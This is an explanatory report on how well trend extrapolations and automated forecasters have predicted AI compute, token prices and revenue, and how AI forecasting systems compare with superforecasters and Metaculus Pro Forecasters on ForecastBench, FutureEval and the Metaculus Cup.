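The same trend does badly if the question is about the best models instead of the largest. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. One of them was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The trend for that month was about 29 times GPT-4's compute, more than nine times what o3 used, so the trend's skill was −1.1 at best. Some models above the threshold, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller ones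 from competitors. A question about "frontier training compute" could mean the best models or the largest, and how well the trend does depends on which is meant.

#### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Until GPT-5, each whole-number GPT model used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

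Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which is called pre-training, and developers then teach it to do useful things, which is called post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the post-training methods behind reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training used so little compute to begin with.

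Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its hypothetical example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

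This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training experiments are slower and more expensive on larger models, and suitable training data takes time to prepare. Anthropic's models were also consistently better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and had considered this a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI doesn't know how much that mattered. The account is plausible, but it rests on outside estimates and inferences about OpenAI's reasons.

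Even a correct forecast of GPT-5's compute might not have helped anyone predict its capability. Based on that compute, an S-curve fitted to earlier models would have predicted that GPT-5 would be weaker than GPT-4.5, but it was stronger on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

#### One training run or all of a company's compute?

Training compute usually means the compute used in the final run that produces the released model. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments, which Epoch AI reports took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. A forecast that OpenAI would use more compute for its next model would have been wrong about the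 final run but probably right about total development compute.

The dollar figures are uncertain because Epoch AI derived them from projections published by The Information, a technology news outlet, and had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its chip costs over. Epoch AI reports that total spending would have risen even under a different guess.

The accuracy of forecasts of the industry's computing power also depends on the measure used. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times. A forecaster who expected "AI capacity" to triple would have slightly overestimated the first and greatly underestimated the second. The two can diverge because newer chips may improve agent speed by more than they increase raw operations per second.

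In September 2025, Epoch AI also forecast that OpenAI's next flagship, "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training couldn't remain a small share of training compute. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it began at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pre-training after eight, at which point tripling it would be a major expense. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips. The forecast is limited as a test of skill because it gives no numerical probability from which to calculate a Brier score, and even a rough assessment would require credible compute estimates for both models.

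### What counts as a fall in price?

The price per token and the cost of solving a problem can move in opposite directions. For example, if a model priced at $10 per million tokens uses 2,000 tokens to solve a problem, the solution costs 2 cents. If a newer model priced at $5 per million uses 10,000 tokens because it reasons for longer, the solution costs 5 cents, or 2.5 times as much, even though the price per token has halved.

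Forecasters also have to decide what to hold constant. Epoch AI held performance constant and tracked the price per token. It picked a score that some model had reached on one of six benchmarks, found the cheapest model that matched it at each date, and fitted an exponential to those prices. Reaching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, exceeded that score for $0.12 per million tokens. Between those two dates, the price fell by a factor of about 27 per year. The fitted curve falls faster, by a factor of 40 per year, because it starts above the first price and ends below the last.

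Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell by a median factor of 50 a year, with individual estimates ranging from 9 to 900. When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onward, the median rose to 200. It warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. It also left out reasoning models, because they use so many more tokens that comparing their token prices with other models' would be misleading.

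Gundlach, Lynch and their co-authors included reasoning models by measuring what it costs to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its price per token, for prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score fell about 5 to 10 times a year among the models that offered the best value:

| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
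|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× |

A factor below 1 means that the cost rose, so the interval for SWE-bench Verified allows for no fall at all.

They give three reasons for finding a slower decline than Epoch AI: they counted the extra tokens, looked at a later period and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The extra tokens may not be the main reason. Epoch AI compared six of its own trends with the cost of running the benchmark, and in the one with the largest gap, the token price fell 400-fold a year and the cost fell 200-fold. However, that check didn't cover reasoning models, which have increased token use the most.

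The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. Although any given score became cheaper to reach, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because each new record needed a larger model or longer reasoning. A forecast that "frontier AI will get cheaper" is therefore correct only if it refers to a fixed level of performance.

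*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in token prices. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, but an exponential curve explained only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The cheapest tier's trend would therefore have been a poor basis for forecasting flagship prices.

Variation in token use also makes costs per task hard to forecast. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents, which feed the same growing context back into the model at each step, varied widely in token use between problems and between runs on the same problem. Higher token use did not bring higher success rates. Anyone resolving a forecast of a coding task's cost would need to average over many runs to establish the current cost.

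#### An index for the whole market

Statistical agencies have dealt with a similar problem in measuring computer prices, since new computers are better than old ones and cost about the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies their methods to AI. One method tracks each model's price from month to month. By this measure, the price per token fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale.

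The other method, a hedonic index, estimates how price depends on quality and then asks how the price of a given quality has changed. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into one capability number θ for each model and fitted

log(price) = α + βθ + δ_t

where β is the extra price that buyers pay for capability and δ_t is a separate term for each month t. The change in δ_t from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. On this measure, prices fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average listed price actually rose slightly over the period. The quality-adjusted price fell because new models offered more capability for similar prices.

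Zhu's result also depends on how he treats errors in the capability numbers and which benchmarks he includes. His central estimates range from a fall of 29% a year to one of 59% (0.34 to 0.89 in natural logarithms). He cannot tell which treatment is correct.

### One price forecast, six verdicts

Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues, and Zhu all measured past prices and did not publish dated forecasts that could be scored. But their rates of decline can be tested as forecasts, since a forecaster who extends a trend would naturally start from a published rate. In 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Suppose one forecaster extends his rate and another extends Epoch AI's median of 50 times a year. The table shows their skill relative to a no-change forecast, with errors measured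 on a logarithmic scale.

| Series that settles the forecast | Fall per year | Skill of "10×" | Skill of "50×" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cost of completing tasks | 13× | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of AIME | 11.7× | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 0.62 | −0.34 |
| Zhu, cheapest highly capable model, per token | 2.3× | −0.74 | −2.7 |
| Zhu, hedonic index, per token | 1.7× | −2.5 | −5.7 |
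| Zhu, same models over time, per token | 1.07× | −31 | −54 |

The 13-fold figure is from a 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman at Epoch AI, which Zhu cites. It covers the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, including different reasoning settings and token budgets.

These series cover different periods, and some overlap with the data behind the forecasts, so the table is an illustration, not a fair test. Still, the results depend more on which series is used than on which of the two forecasts is used. "Ten times cheaper each year" almost exactly matches the cost of AIME, but it does much worse than assuming no change for the price of the average model on sale.

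The fourth row is the closest to a real test of Epoch AI's trend. It uses a similar method, tracking the lowest token price among models above a fixed capability level, and starts in January 2025, just as Epoch AI's data end. The level is the 75th percentile of models on sale at the start. The price fell 2.3 times a year, far less than Epoch AI's 50. Only seven models were above the level in January 2025, and allowing for errors in the capability estimates gives a range of 1.2 to 4.3 times a year, but even 4.3 is a small fraction of Epoch AI's rate. Part of the difference may arise because Epoch AI began each series when a model set a new record, and a level of performance tends to be most expensive when only one model can reach it.

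#### Does the recent price trend continue?

Zhu's hedonic index also allows a test of a simpler extrapolation, that prices will keep falling at their recent pace. The log of the index fell by 0.81 over the 11 months from February to December 2025. At the same pace, it would have fallen by another 0.52 over the next seven months, making prices about 40% lower. Instead, it rose by 0.05 (95% interval −0.19 to +0.28), so a no-change forecast would have been far more accurate than the trend.

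This is because the index falls in steps. February and September 2025 account for half of the total change, and most of the September step came from the release of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Price changes for models already on sale contributed almost nothing in those months. Forecasting quality-adjusted prices over a few months therefore largely means forecasting whether someone will release a cheap and capable model, which a smooth exponential cannot represent.

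#### A revised answer

Estimates can also change after publication. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, reported that the logarithm of the index had fallen by 0.73 a year. The November revision dropped the last month of data and lowered this to 0.51. Zhu had taken August's prices from current web pages and all earlier prices from archived ones, and most of August's apparent fall came from this change of source. The median price of the 203 models that he could follow from July to August had not changed.

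He made the change after seeing the August result, overriding a rule he had set in advance. This would usually be suspicious, but his explanation is convincing and he reports both figures. A forecast of a 0.7 fall would have been almost exactly right in August but noticeably too high by November.

The revision also withdrew the paper's claim about the cost per completed task. Zhu calculated three versions of that series, which start in different months because they use different windows:

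| Method | Period | Change per year, in logarithms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 – July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 – July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 – July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The data do not show whether the cost of a task rose or fell, because all three intervals include zero. The estimates themselves differ widely, with the cost more than doubling each year on the second measure and falling by over a third on the last. The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that it applied to every earlier month. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's set of cheapest options, so they are not evidence against the 13-fold decline. A careful question about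 task costs would need token counts from both the start and the end of the forecast period.

### The revenue forecast for 2025

The Metaculus crowd had, if anything, slightly overestimated economic indicators. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 predicted most benchmarks well but greatly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

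Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Of the 111 who gave an 80% range, about 64 (58%) gave one that contained the result. On the benchmark questions, 81% of ranges did. All 111 revenue ranges were checked against the same result, so the low share reflects a single surprise rather than repeated overconfidence.

The revenue forecast was still much more accurate than assuming no change. On a logarithmic scale, its skill relative to that baseline was 0.66 using the survey's starting value and 0.59 using a corrected one. Respondents expected revenue to grow quickly but underestimated how quickly.

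One possible explanation is that they forecast total revenue for the year instead of the higher annualised figure. Ajeya Cotra misunderstood the question this way, but it probably didn't affect her forecast of about $17 billion. Although that was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025, she later realised that she had calculated it by multiplying the survey's starting value, which was already annualised.

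Epoch AI thinks the same is true of most respondents. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify.

A better explanation is that the survey gave forecasters an outdated starting value. It put combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, totalling $6.4 billion.

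Epoch AI tested how much this mattered. Many respondents had expected revenue to double or triple, so it tripled the corrected value, which gives $19.2 billion. That is still $11.2 billion too low. A different version of the test keeps the growth that the median forecast implied:

16 / 4.7 ≈ 3.4

6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

On a logarithmic scale, the outdated value accounts for about 28% of the miss in Epoch AI's version and 48% in the other, so at least half of the error remains in both. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which the typical respondent did not expect.

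The miss is notable because these respondents were unusually bullish about AI. It also went against the common view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical use. Cotra says she had shared that view in earlier years, but in her 2025 forecasts she overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated practical use. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had worse data on real-world effects than on benchmarks, and the survey's own starting value is an example.

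Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion in annualised revenue, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she gives for December 2025, and a fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. If she chose the multiple first, she intended a much higher forecast than the one she published, and her apparent accuracy will depend on which figure is used.

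### Spending on compute

Forecasts of company spending have also been too low where growth was fastest. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the answers of both superforecasters and experts implied that spending on the most expensive training run would grow by less than 20% a year. By comparison, projections that Epoch AI used imply that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by 80% between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year.

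These figures do not settle the tournament's questions, because they cover a company's whole research or compute budget and the questions were about a single training run. If GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, OpenAI may have spent less on that run even as its overall budget nearly doubled. The largest runs at other companies were still becoming very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million.

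The $9 billion figure for OpenAI in 2025 was also a projection when Epoch AI used it in September of that year. Scoring a forecast against it would partly measure agreement with another forecast. Judging who was right about spending would require waiting for accounts that separate the costs of experiments, final training runs and serving customers.

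## How do automated forecasters compare with skilled people on questions in general?

Unlike a trend line, people and automated forecasters with access to the news can take account of a report that a company is about to release a cheap new model. By late 2026, the best automated forecasters were about as accurate as skilled people on short-range questions about politics, business and many other subjects. The strength of the evidence for this depends on whether the people and the systems answered the same questions, and on whether the answers were already public when the systems made their forecasts.

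### From a question to a probability

One of the best-documented systems is the AIA Forecaster, from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. It gives the same yes/no question to several copies of a language model, called agents, which research it separately. Each agent chooses its own search terms and uses the results to decide what to look up next (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, *AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

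Searching matters most when there is recent news. In one prediction market, people bet on whether xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that it would come out just after 4 July, and the market's probability jumped to 95–99%. A language model without search would have missed the announcement, because its training data often end a year or more earlier.

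The agent then uses what it has found to estimate a probability. Much of this work is finding a base rate and considering what would make this case different. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reproduces the instructions that Metaculus gives its own simple bots for this step. Metaculus has the model write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and reminds it that the world usually changes slowly.

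Agents often disagree because one has missed an article or another has picked a poor base rate. Averaging their forecasts removes much of this noise, and Alur and colleagues found the simple average hard to beat. When they asked a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for points of disagreement, runs new searches to settle them and then gives a probability.

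The last step corrects a bias. Language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%. The AIA Forecaster adjusts for this with Platt scaling, which stretches the odds on a logarithmic scale:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and p′ is the adjusted one. When b is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%. For example, with a = 0 and b = 2, 60% becomes 69% and 10% becomes 1.2%. This improves the average score if the model's forecasts are too close to 50%, but it leads to larger penalties for mistakes. If the 10% event happens, the adjustment raises the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.4.

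Search makes automated forecasters more accurate, but only slightly if the search is poor. On ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.123 without search and 0.114 when agents directed their own searches using the better of two search services. With the other service and a fixed search procedure, the score was 0.122. Poor search may explain why Karger and colleagues had earlier found no improvement from it. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which summarizes lessons from its bot tournaments, estimates that a good harness improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, though developers who add sources may also be more careful in other ways.

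### Tests on past questions

Alur and colleagues tested their system mostly on questions about events that had already happened, which let them compare it with the superforecasters who had answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The table gives Brier scores.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set (498) | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
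| ForecastBench, updated set (602) | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| ForecastBench, market questions only (76) | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Heavily traded markets (1,610) | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

The system's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', but it did worse than the market price on heavily traded markets. The comparison with the market price used 1,610 forecasts, but these cover only 322 markets at five dates each, so they provide less independent evidence than forecasts on 1,610 separate markets would. Averaging the system's forecasts with the market price did better than the price alone, which means the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. The result on the 76 market questions depended on giving the system the market price. Without it, the score was 0.085.

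The superforecasters made their forecasts before the events, but the AIA Forecaster made many of its forecasts afterwards. To make the test fair, the researchers had to hide from it everything published after the forecast date, which is difficult. One of their example questions is whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. An agent that is supposed to have no information from after July 2024 might search for "Google stock price analysis" and get an article that gives the later price. Even if the search service is set to exclude newer articles, it can get an article's date wrong, and websites update old pages.

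Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked information in this way, but an agent reads many results. If it read 40 for one question and leaks occurred independently, it would have a 49% chance of seeing at least one. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many may not reveal the answer.

If the answers to about 15 of the 498 questions (3%) had fully leaked, that would account for the AIA Forecaster's whole lead over the superforecasters, which was 0.0034 in Brier score on the original set. When the system can read the answer to a question, its Brier score on that question is near 0 instead of roughly 0.11.

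The researchers used another language model to flag leaks and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. In that sample, the model had caught 16 real leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. The researchers then rescored their system without the flagged responses. In a harsher check, they replaced its forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags. They concluded that leaks did not explain their results, although removing flagged responses leaves in any leaks the model missed.

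Answers can also leak through the language model's training data, if developers trained the model after the event. Details of the question, such as the market's closing date, can reveal the answer too. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and the market closed in August, the event probably happened. Alur and colleagues therefore showed their system only the originally announced closing date.

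The surest way to prevent an automated forecaster from having already seen the answers is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In a small live test on active prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster was about as accurate as the market.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses only questions about future events, so their answers can't leak. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the benchmark after its 2025 update in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, competing systems get 500 new yes/no questions. Half are template questions about public datasets. The other half, such as whether a human will step on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A forecaster's overall score weights the two halves equally.

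The main human comparison is the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from July 2024. Alur and colleagues report that about eight superforecasters answered each question. A system that entered in 2026 answered none of the same questions, so a difference in their plain Brier scores would partly reflect whose questions were easier.

ForecastBench corrects for this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how badly the market price itself did. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.07, and a new system scored 0.15 on questions where the market scored 0.14. The system's raw score is worse, but it was only 0.01 behind the market and the superforecasters were 0.03 behind, so the system would rank higher. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates difficulty and skill together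 from everyone's results:

score of forecaster i on question j = effect of forecaster i + difficulty of question j + error

This works as long as the sets of questions overlap somewhere. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison relied on older models that had answered some of the same questions as each, and errors can build up when forecasters are compared indirectly like this.

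In autumn 2025, the superforecasters were still ahead, with an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better) against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The best model score was improving by about 0.016 a year. From this trend, Bastani and colleagues projected that language models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Automated forecasters seem to have caught up with skilled people slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate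 as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

High p-values don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, because a test with too little data can also give high p-values. The institute says only that the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for AI. The systems' steady earlier improvement and the number of them now close to the superforecasters also support parity. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

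#### Copying the market

Dataset questions suit language models, which can look up many figures quickly. Market questions more often concern one-off events, but Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those too. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, had reported in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, after a February 2026 survey, that the nearest system's error on market questions was still almost 50% larger than the superforecasters'.

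ForecastBench shows systems the market price on its main leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A system can score well by copying the price, but it would be much less useful on a question that has no market.

Copying market prices doesn't explain everything these systems can do. On the 76 market questions in the AIA Forecaster's test, the system scored 0.085 without seeing the price, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). But the test used past questions, so leaked information may have helped the system. The institute did not say how far the forecasts from Cassi's system departed from the prices it saw.

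#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, mainly because AI systems keep improving while the human results date from a single exercise in 2024. In that exercise, superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. In experiments from the research project that first identified superforecasters, teams did better than individuals. Taking the median of eight separate forecasts gives the benefit of averaging but not of discussion.

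Some of the superforecasters in the February survey had also warned that because ForecastBench tests many systems every two weeks, one might eventually beat the human score by luck. This is a good reason to distrust the exact rank of the top system, but luck is a less convincing explanation for several independent teams arriving near the same level within a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its announcement that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that round to have the same flaw as the earlier one if superforecasters again work alone and answer only once.

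Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, cites a *Financial Times* test as evidence that superforecasters are still better than AI. The test covered the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters had beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they gave it a 100% chance, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. But going from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year.

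### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus avoids most of these problems by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten Pro Forecasters competes with a team of ten bots. Wilson reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the bots for the team by their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection.

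The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. For an event that happens, it is

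score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots gave 60% and the Pros 80%, the score is −29. If the event doesn't happen, the bots gave 40% to the actual outcome and the Pros 20%, so the score is +69. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season so far:

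| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to +6.0 |

The summer interval is calculated from the reported p-value. The bots showed no improvement over the first four seasons, then almost caught up with the Pros within a year. On a yes/no question, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. An average of −0.26 would mean 59.8% instead of 60%.

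#### What the summer result can show

The Pros' summer lead had a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. A p-value that high corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 standard errors, which gives

standard error ≈ 0.26 / 0.0816 ≈ 3.2 points

A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a gap of 0.26, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.13, 24 times smaller than it was. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so this would take about 24², or roughly 580, times as many questions. If the summer comparison used about 100 questions, as the spring one did, that comes to about 58,000. Even then, a real gap of 0.26 would reach significance only about half the time.

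The Pros' estimated summer lead of a quarter of a point is too small to matter in practice, and its interval is wide enough to include a six-point lead for either side. The summer estimate is also less precise than the spring one, which had a standard error of 1.8. The bots' improvement from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is well within chance (p = 0.784). Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to +2.1. The Pros may therefore still have a modest lead, but no longer the large one they held in 2025.

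#### Picking the right bots

Only the best bots nearly tied with the Pros. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament into one team, it scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the top ten had been in 2024. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one bot to another, but it can't help if most of the added bots are less accurate. An automated forecaster chosen without checking its record is unlikely to match a Pro.

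The best individual forecasters were still people. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. In spring, nine Pros beat every bot. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because luck can easily move one person or bot several places. They also add up points over all questions, which penalises bots that missed some. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had an average score that would have placed it fifth, among the Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th.

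### The Metaculus Cup

The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* calls the Cup the platform's most popular tournament for people and adds that bots can enter but can't win prizes. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The system finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

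Automated forecasters also did well in the spring Cup, where a system from the startup Preseen finished third behind two people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded from that result that people and AI were statistically tied, given how much luck a competition of about fifty questions involves.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the match against the Pros. With hundreds of entrants and few questions, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky. The top five places also don't show how well the average bot or person did. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters, whereas Metaculus chose the Pros for their track records. The scoring also rewards entrants whose forecasts stay close to the right answer for longest. A bot can check the news on every question around the clock, so it may earn points by updating sooner than people do, even if its judgment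 is no better. The forecaster Robert de Neufville compares Cup results to exhibition matches in his newsletter, Telling the Future, although he works with Preseen and thinks that AI systems are now close to human performance.

The Cup's questions run for about four months at most, and the spring FutureEval questions also resolved within a few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead. Competent automated forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

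Automated forecasters may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change in the law would affect crime rates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand them. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten a year later thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and the institute was preparing a new test.

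## Are automated methods also accurate about AI itself?

Automated forecasters have nearly tied with skilled people on questions about elections, petrol prices and many other subjects, but this is weak evidence of how well they forecast AI. AI questions could be easier for them because benchmark scores have a long public record, or harder because the field changes quickly and a language model's training data end months or years before it makes a forecast.

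Tournament scores for AI questions alone would help settle this. ForecastBench groups its questions by source (prediction markets or datasets), and neither group contains only AI questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grouping. We have not checked whether FutureEval or ForecastBench has published results by topic, or scores for bots on benchmark, compute or price questions.

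Yuan and colleagues found that a system that answers related questions separately can contradict itself. This matters for benchmark questions, which often come as a series of thresholds. The system might give a 30% chance that a score will pass 80% and a 35% chance that it will pass 90%, even though any score that passes 90% also passes 80%. They trained a second model to compare the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and it reduced the size of such contradictions by about 83% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

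### Forecasting scientific advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter were in AI, taken from lists of prominent papers and from benchmark leaderboards. Most of the others appeared in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*.

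A language model turned each paper's abstract into up to four kinds of question. A yes/no question asks whether someone will achieve the result by a given date, and often has an altered version whose correct answer is "no". A multiple-choice question asks which of four approaches will work, and a date question asks when the result will appear. The last kind asks for a proposed method, which a language model grades. Its grades agreed only weakly with those of human experts (a correlation of 0.34), so the table omits them.

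| Model | Training data end | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late |
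| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late |

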